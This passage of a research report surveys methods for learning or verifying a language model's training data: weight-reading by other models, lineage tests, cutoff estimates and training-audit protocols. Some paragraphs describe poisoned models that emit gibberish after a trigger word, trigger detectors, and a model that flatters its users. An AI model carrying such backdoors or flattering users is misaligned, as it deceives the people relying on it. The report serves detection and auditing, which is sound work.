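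A general-purpose language model might be able to read another network's weights without a base model or labelled examples. In November 2026, Takehi and colleagues at MIT gave GPT-6 Astra the weights of four small networks as plain text. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) recounts that it correctly named the video game each network had learned to play, without a list of options. But when it had only the weights, it failed in all four attempts to pick out a language model that flattered its users.

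Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, warns that a correct answer may come from what the interpreting model already knows about popular datasets. Ahmed gave Claude Opus 5.5 all the weights of small image classifiers, about 125,000 numbers each, and asked what they had been trained on. For two networks trained on CIFAR-10, Claude named the dataset with at least 90% confidence. But it gave the same answer for all three networks trained on photographs of fast food. CIFAR-10 is the best-known dataset with ten classes and images of the size these networks accept, so Claude could have guessed it from the shape of the network alone.

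Ahmed ran two further tests to distinguish reading the weights from guessing. The first scrambled the weights of a CIFAR-10 network, and Claude still named CIFAR-10, though with only 45% confidence. The second reordered the network's outputs. Claude correctly found which four outputs belonged together, so it had read something from the weights, but it then labelled them in CIFAR-10's usual order and mistook cars and trucks for deer and horses. Given a network that classified satellite images with 99.6% accuracy, Claude described animal photographs and interpreted the output for trees as "frog".

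Ahmed tested one model, mostly with a single run per network, but the warning applies to any method in which a language model interprets the evidence. A language model asked about another's pre-training data could answer "web pages, code and Wikipedia" without using the weights, and it would usually be right. A correct answer is informative only if it changes when someone scrambles the weights or substitutes a network trained on something less familiar.

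By that standard, some models do read weights. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) repeated the game experiment in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*. Both GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 named the right game in all 12 attempts, but fell to chance when the weights were scrambled. They mainly read the first layer, which works like a map of where objects appeared on the screen during training. On new games the researchers designed, GPT-6 Astra recovered the layout but usually got the rules wrong. It called a game about a falling asteroid "Frogger" in all three runs.

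Goworek and colleagues also found a direct trace of training data in a small language model. They trained one 190-million-parameter model on ordinary text and another on text that included poisoned examples, which taught it to write gibberish after a trigger word. GPT-6 Astra identified the poisoned model in all ten runs by comparing the two models' input embeddings, the weights that a model keeps for each token in its vocabulary. A few special tokens that hardly ever occur in normal text had trained embeddings in the poisoned model, but their embeddings in the clean model still looked like random starting values.

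Here the weights do show that something was in the training data, but only for single tokens. The clue is useless for ordinary words, which occur in every large corpus. It also disappears in models that use the same weights for input and output, because training then adjusts every token's weights at every step. Even where the clue is present, it has to be interpreted, and GPT-6 Astra took the special tokens for the trigger when they had probably come from the gibberish.

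Language models can also be trained to read weights. Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Weight Oracles*, trained one to detect hidden triggers in networks with only about 2,000 parameters, and it reached an AUC of 0.93 on a standard type of trigger. It needs no base model for comparison, but it detects triggers rather than training data.

### From fine-tuning to pre-training

The methods that say most about training data all need something besides the weights.

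| Method | What it needs besides the weights | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| SELECT (Morris and colleagues) | The base model, a search corpus and rough training settings | Texts with a similar effect on the weights |
| WARP (Huang and colleagues) | The base model, a list of domains and labelled examples of each | The share of each domain |
| Activation differences (Minder and colleagues) | The base model and any web text | The subject of narrow fine-tuning |
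| Self-description (Goel and colleagues) | The base model and thousands of labelled fine-tuned copies | A topic or headline |
| Adapter classifiers (Rane; Han and colleagues) | Labelled adapters for the same base model | A domain or attributes from a fixed list |

None of them identifies the documents a developer used. If a developer does not name the base model, lineage tests (covered in the next section) can sometimes identify it. But pre-training has no earlier model to identify because it starts from random weights. Developers rarely publish these weights, and a text's gradient at that point is probably a poor guide to its effect after trillions of tokens of training. Finlayson lists even the narrower problem of inferring an open-weight model's training settings as an open question.

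The amount of pre-training data is another obstacle. Morris and colleagues point out that a fine-tuning dataset often takes up less than a gigabyte, far less than the weights of a large model, whereas a model may lack the capacity to memorise its pre-training data. The weights of OLMo 2 1B, for example, take up about 2 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Its four trillion tokens of pre-training data, at about four bytes each, take up about 16 terabytes, which is 8,000 times as much. Even compressed to a tenth of its size, the text would be 800 times larger than the weights. Many different collections of text must therefore lead to the same weights, so no method could reconstruct the full collection from them.

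This argument does not rule out picking the training documents from a list. At 1,000 tokens per document, four trillion tokens make four billion documents. Recording which of eight billion candidates were members would take eight billion bits, or one gigabyte, which is smaller than the weights. Nothing suggests that a model stores such a record in readable form, since inserting a document once barely changed its log-likelihood in the OLMo experiment. An auditor would also need the eight billion documents before reading the record.

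## Checking a developer's account of how a model was trained

Nobody knows how to reconstruct a model's pre-training data from its weights, but checking a developer's claim about that data is easier. Released weights or outputs are often enough to check a claim that a model is a fine-tuned version of another, such as Llama 2. Dated texts give a rough check on a claim that the data ends at a certain date, such as December 2023. Checking a claim that the model trained on one dataset and nothing else requires records that the developer kept during training.

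### Descent from another model

A model fine-tuned from OLMo 2 starts from weights trained on OLMo 2's published data, which makes that data part of the new model's history even if its developer doesn't mention it. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether one model was derived from another by using the order in which the earlier model processed its training texts.

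The test works because models partly forget the texts they were trained on. *The archai of palimpsestic memorization* (Potts, 2026), a co-author's explanation of the idea, gives an example from OLMo 2 7B. The model's loss on one inserted text fell from about 2.74 to 2.48 within 25 updates, then gradually rose to between 2.50 and 2.55. A model has less time to forget texts from late in training, so when finished it tends to predict them slightly better than texts from early on. Models derived from it inherit this pattern.

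1. Draw a random sample of the earlier model's training texts, and note each text's position $t_i$ in the training order.
2. Compute the log-likelihood of each text under the suspected descendant, and subtract its log-likelihood under a model known to be unrelated.
3. Compute Spearman's rank correlation between these differences and the positions:

$$r=\text{Spearman}\left(\log\frac{P_{\text{suspect}}(x_i)}{P_{\text{unrelated}}(x_i)},\;t_i\right)$$

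An unrelated model's predictions cannot depend on how someone else shuffled their data. If the shuffle was random, any correlation between such a model's predictions and the data order is due to chance, so the p-value is valid whatever the texts are. Tests that use canaries rely on the same reasoning.

The correlations are small, mostly between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many texts. If there is no real relationship, $r\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ texts behaves roughly like a standard normal variable. A correlation of 0.01 over a million texts is ten standard deviations from zero, which would happen by chance about once in $10^{23}$ tests. A correlation of 0.001 over the same texts is only one standard deviation from zero, which could easily happen by chance.

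Kuditipudi and colleagues ran the test on 41 public models that other people had fine-tuned from Pythia or OLMo. The p-value was at most $10^{-8}$ for all but six. The three weakest results came from small Pythia descendants whose fine-tuning had badly damaged their ability to predict ordinary text. The test also works without token probabilities, because a tester can estimate them from generated tokens. The task is much harder if the tester has only text generated by the suspect model. In one version for this case, the tester repeats the last part of the earlier model's training with the data reshuffled. This gave a median p-value of about 0.001 from 640 tokens of OLMo 2 7B's output.

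The same experiments exposed an error in a model's documentation. EleutherAI, the group behind Pythia, says it trained pythia-2.8b-deduped on a version of the Pile without duplicates. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that the model's predictions instead follow the training order of the original Pile, with a p-value of $10^{-60}$. As outsiders, they could detect this only because EleutherAI had published the training order.

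Few developers publish the order of their training data. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing the order of a harmless part of it, such as the Wikipedia articles. Some kinds of training may also leave only a faint trace of the order. In the OLMo experiment by Banaei and colleagues, documents from early and late in mid-training had about the same effect because the learning rate fell to zero. A positive result also does not strictly prove that the suspect model inherited any weights, since a model trained from scratch on the same texts in the same order would show the correlation too.

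#### Comparing the weights directly

In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) need only the weights of both models, not any training data. A language model is a stack of blocks, each of which computes a correction and adds it to its input. In the part of the block they examine, one weight matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ transforms the input and another, $W_{\text{out}}$, returns the result to the original size. Their product $M=W_{\text{out}}W_{\text{in}}$ is a square matrix.

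Training gives this product a component along the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. This happens in unrelated models too, so Thakur and Khoury remove that component:

$$R=M-\frac{\text{tr}(M)}{d}\,I$$

Here $\text{tr}(M)$ is the sum of the diagonal entries and $d$ is the number of rows. For example,

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}-3&1\\2&-1\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{gives}\quad R=\begin{pmatrix}-1&1\\2&1\end{pmatrix}$$

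because the diagonal adds up to −4, and the formula takes away −2 from each of its two entries. The lineage score is the average cosine similarity between the remainders $R$ of corresponding blocks in the two models. It is 1 for identical weights and close to 0 for models that started from different random weights.

| Model compared with Llama 2 7B | Relation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Descendant | 0.995 |
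| Vicuna 7B | Descendant | 0.996 |
| Code Llama 7B | Descendant with extensive further pre-training | 0.336 |
| Seven models of the same shape | Trained independently | 0.0004 or less |

The method classifies two models as related if their score exceeds the highest score among models known to be unrelated. With only seven unrelated models, the formal p-value cannot go below one in eight, however high the related models score. But even Code Llama scores about 800 times as high as any unrelated model. The score also separated every descendant from every non-descendant among small GPT-2 models that Thakur and Khoury trained themselves.

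The comparison requires two models with the same number of layers and the same width, and it cannot show which came first. It also detects only inherited weights. When Thakur and Khoury trained a new model from scratch to imitate another model's outputs, the two models scored about 0.002, so a developer that trained on a rival's outputs would pass this test.

### Estimating when the data ends

Developers often state a cutoff date for their training data. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) checked such dates using old versions of Wikipedia pages. They collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited pages from April 2016 to April 2023 and computed a model's average perplexity on each month's versions. The month with the lowest perplexity is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia. Using the same pages for every month greatly reduces the differences in topic that would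 distort a comparison between old and new articles.

Pythia and two other models trained on the Pile had their lowest perplexity on Wikipedia versions from March 2020, the date of the Wikipedia copy in that dataset. RedPajama, an open model trained on data that included a March 2023 copy, had its lowest perplexity on versions from mid-2019. Cheng and colleagues searched RedPajama's training data and found that over 80% of the Wikipedia text came from versions before 2023, mostly in web crawls, which contain many old copies of pages. Deduplication had not removed these copies because they differed slightly. The developer's stated date was correct, but the model had trained mainly on older versions.

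An early effective cutoff is therefore poor evidence that a developer has misstated its dates. The method also needs several dated versions of each candidate text, and its result applies only to texts of that kind, because a model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia may differ from its cutoff for tax law.

A more recent method needs no candidate texts. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) give a model the words "In 1960 there", and the same phrase for every other year from 1950 to 2050, and compare the probabilities of "was" and "were" with those of "is", "are" and "will". They estimate the cutoff as the first year for which the past-tense words are less likely than the others. Across 13 base models, the estimate was off by 0.85 years on average, compared with 2.71 years for the Wikipedia method. For OLMo 2 1B, it moved from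 2021 to 2023 after the second stage of pre-training, which matches the true cutoff of December 2023.

Neither method can show that a model saw nothing written after a certain date. In *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) trained a model on classical Chinese books, filtered to keep only those written before 1840, then tested it on court annals compiled in the twentieth century. Its loss per character, relative to a modern model's, was 38% higher on events after 1840 than on events up to 1820. But the rise began in the 1820s, because the court chronicles in the training data mostly end in 1820. A search of the training data also found later material that neither the filters nor the tests on the model had caught, including at least four whole books, about 0.05% of the text.

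For commercial models, outsiders cannot check the estimates against the training data. *LLMLagBench* (2025) lists several dates for Claude Sonnet 4. The developer gives January 2025, the model's own answer is April 2024, and the benchmark's measurements point to changes in February 2023 and December 2024. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model may have information about events up to a few months after its stated cutoff. The release date is the only firm limit on how recent that information can be, and even that limit does not hold if the developer later adds information to the system prompt.

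### Proof-of-Training-Data

Evidence about the whole dataset has to come from the developer. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposed a protocol in which the developer gives an auditor the data, the code and a series of checkpoints in confidence. The auditor checks whether the data could have produced the checkpoints.

1. Before training, the developer computes a hash of every document, which changes completely if anything in the document changes.
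2. The developer combines the hashes with a random number to get the seed for the training run. The seed determines the initial weights and the order of the data.
3. The developer trains the model and saves checkpoints at regular intervals.
4. The auditor recomputes the seed from the hashes, and confirms that it gives the reported initial weights and order.
5. The auditor tests whether each checkpoint shows signs of recent training on the documents that supposedly came just before it.
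6. The auditor repeats the training between a few pairs of checkpoints and compares the results with the saved weights.

The protocol ties the seed to the data to prevent a dishonest developer from forging a plausible record for data it never used. Changing a single letter in one document changes the seed and therefore the order of the entire dataset. If the checkpoints fit the order that the declared data produces, the developer almost certainly fixed that data before training began.

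Step 5 relies on the same partial forgetting as the lineage test. For a document $d$ and a checkpoint $W$, Choi and colleagues compute

$$m(d,W)=\text{average loss on held-out texts}-\text{loss on }d$$

and look at how much this value rises from one checkpoint to the next. Suppose the loss on a document falls from 3.30 to 3.18 between two checkpoints, while the average loss on held-out texts falls from 3.25 to 3.23. Then $m$ rises from −0.05 to 0.05. The improvement of 0.10 beyond the general trend suggests that the model trained on the document in between. A single document's rise may be noise, so the auditor averages over many.

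Choi and colleagues tried this on a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, trained on 8.8 billion tokens, with a checkpoint every 1,000 updates. On average, documents showed the largest rise at the first checkpoint after the model had trained on them. Testing 1% of the documents was enough, and it took about 1.3% of the computation used for training. The retraining in step 6 takes more computation and requires hardware that can repeat parts of the original run. The auditor also has to allow for small differences, because hardware noise slightly changes the final weights even when the same training is repeated.

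The protocol doesn't cover reinforcement learning, because the model generates the data during training and the developer cannot hash it in advance. An auditor could use the protocol to verify a reasoning model's pre-training and still know nothing about much of its post-training.

### Training Witnesses

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, September 2026) presents a system that moves most of the checking into the training run. A recording program runs alongside training and adds an entry to a signed log at every update. Each entry contains a hash of the data batch and compact fingerprints of the model's state before and after the update. The entries form a chain, so nobody can later change one without invalidating the signatures.

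After recording an update, the program randomly selects whether to repeat it from the saved state and compare the result with the log. In the experiments, it repeated 1% of updates. The developer cannot predict which updates will be repeated, and an outsider can check the finished log without retraining anything.

If the training data is public, an outsider can use the log to verify that this data produced the model and that a given benchmark item was not in it. If the developer releases only the weights, an outsider can still verify that a benchmark item was absent, without seeing the rest of the data. Liu and Sharma claim that fully open training is protected against both "inclusion attacks", in which a developer secretly trains on undeclared data, and "exclusion attacks", in which it falsely claims to have left something out. For open-weight models, they claim protection only against inclusion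 attacks.

To answer a query about a passage, the system compares hashes of fixed-length runs of tokens with those in the log. Like other searches for matching text, this misses paraphrases and translations.

Recording is practical for research models. Training a model with two billion parameters on two processors took at most 1.19 times as long with recording and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. Liu and Sharma measured this over short runs, and nobody has reported the added time and memory for a frontier model on thousands of processors. Outsiders also have to trust that the developer cannot tamper with the recording program while it runs on the developer's own machines. Liu and Sharma make tampering harder by scrambling the program's code, but they describe the scrambled program's security as an engineering assumption. Their formal proof assumes a stronger cryptographic method instead.

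### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method that convinces an auditor that a statement is true without revealing the data or weights behind it, so it would remove much of the need for trust. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) distinguishes proofs that cover every training update from less computationally demanding proofs about some property of the result. Proving every update is still slow. Liu and Sharma cite a system that takes a little under a second per update for a model with only 10 million parameters, and they consider that impractical.

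*zkLLMPoT* (2026) uses an approach that requires less computation. An auditor chooses some texts, and the developer proves that its secret weights reach a claimed score on them. The proof does not cover the training updates, so the computation does not grow with their number. This approach could give outsiders a trustworthy loss for a closed model, which many of the membership tests in this report require. They would still need a way to judge whether that loss is suspiciously low.

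### Data the developer did not declare

An auditor who suspects that a developer left documents out of its account usually doesn't have those documents. The methods differ most in how they handle this.

| Method | What it checks | What it can reveal about undeclared data |
|---|---|---|
| Lineage tests | Whether one model descends from another | Only that an undisclosed ancestor's data is part of the history |
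| Effective cutoffs | Which dates the model's training text fits best | A large amount of text from outside the stated period |
| Proof-of-Training-Data | Whether the declared data produced the checkpoints | Large additions, mainly in the parts the auditor retrains |
| Training Witnesses | Whether each recorded update used the recorded data | Undeclared updates, if enough of them occurred |

The overfitting test in Proof-of-Training-Data cannot find undeclared documents, because the auditor has to supply the documents to test. Choi and colleagues confirmed this by secretly adding data to one of the 18 segments between checkpoints. The overfitting test showed nothing unusual, even when they added 50% more web text. Retraining the segment on the declared data alone revealed the addition, because it produced different weights. Retraining also revealed an addition of only 5% when the extra data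 was computer code.

The auditor still has to retrain the right segment. If one of 18 segments contains undeclared data and the auditor retrains two at random, the chance of including it is one in nine. A large addition makes the weights change more than usual between two checkpoints, so the auditor knows where to look, but a small addition may not. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot yet detect copyright violations, which may involve only a few documents.

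Training Witnesses can detect undeclared data without anyone outside having a copy, because repeating an update with only the recorded data gives the wrong result. The chance of detection depends on how many updates used undeclared data. If the program repeats each update with a probability of 1%, the chance that it repeats at least one of $k$ altered updates is

$$1-0.99^k$$

| Altered updates | Chance of detection |
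|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 300 | 95% |

In Liu and Sharma's experiments, detection rates closely matched their theoretical predictions, and the checks caught nearly all insertions large enough to poison a model. But a whole benchmark can fit into a single update. The MATH test set has about 1.4 million tokens, and each update in OLMo 2 1B's mid-training used about 2.1 million. An auditor who checked 1% of updates would miss a single undeclared copy 99% of the time. In the small models that Schaeffer and colleagues trained, scores rose sharply only after about 100 copies. If those copies were spread over 100 updates, the same audit would have a 63% chance of detecting at least one. An auditor can demand a higher checking rate to be more certain, but this would cost the developer more.

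If a repeated update fails the check, the auditor knows that something was wrong but not which documents the developer used. That may be enough to reject a claim that the declared dataset was complete.

### Models trained without records

Research has not shown that final weights alone can establish a model's full training history. Many different collections of text must lead to the same weights, and differences in training order and discarded checkpoints add further possible histories. A lineage test can establish one step in the history, and WARP and the method of Morris and colleagues can suggest what kind of text a developer used for fine-tuning. Neither approach rules out other data that left little trace.

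Developers cannot produce the missing records after training. Proof-of-Training-Data requires a seed computed from the data before training starts, and Training Witnesses requires the recording program to run throughout. A developer could retrain the model with proper records, but hardware noise would normally keep the new run from producing exactly the same weights, so the records would not certify the model already in use.

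Developers who happened to save the right files can still provide partial evidence. EleutherAI did not follow any such protocol, but it published Pythia's checkpoints and data order. Choi and colleagues ran their overfitting test on three Pythia models and found the expected pattern. This supports EleutherAI's account of the declared data but cannot rule out training on additional, undeclared data.

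Records also cover only the training run that produced them. If a developer logged a model's fine-tuning but nobody recorded the base model's training, the base model's data remains unknown. Similarly, a log can be used to verify which synthetic texts a model was trained on, but not the training data of the model that generated them.
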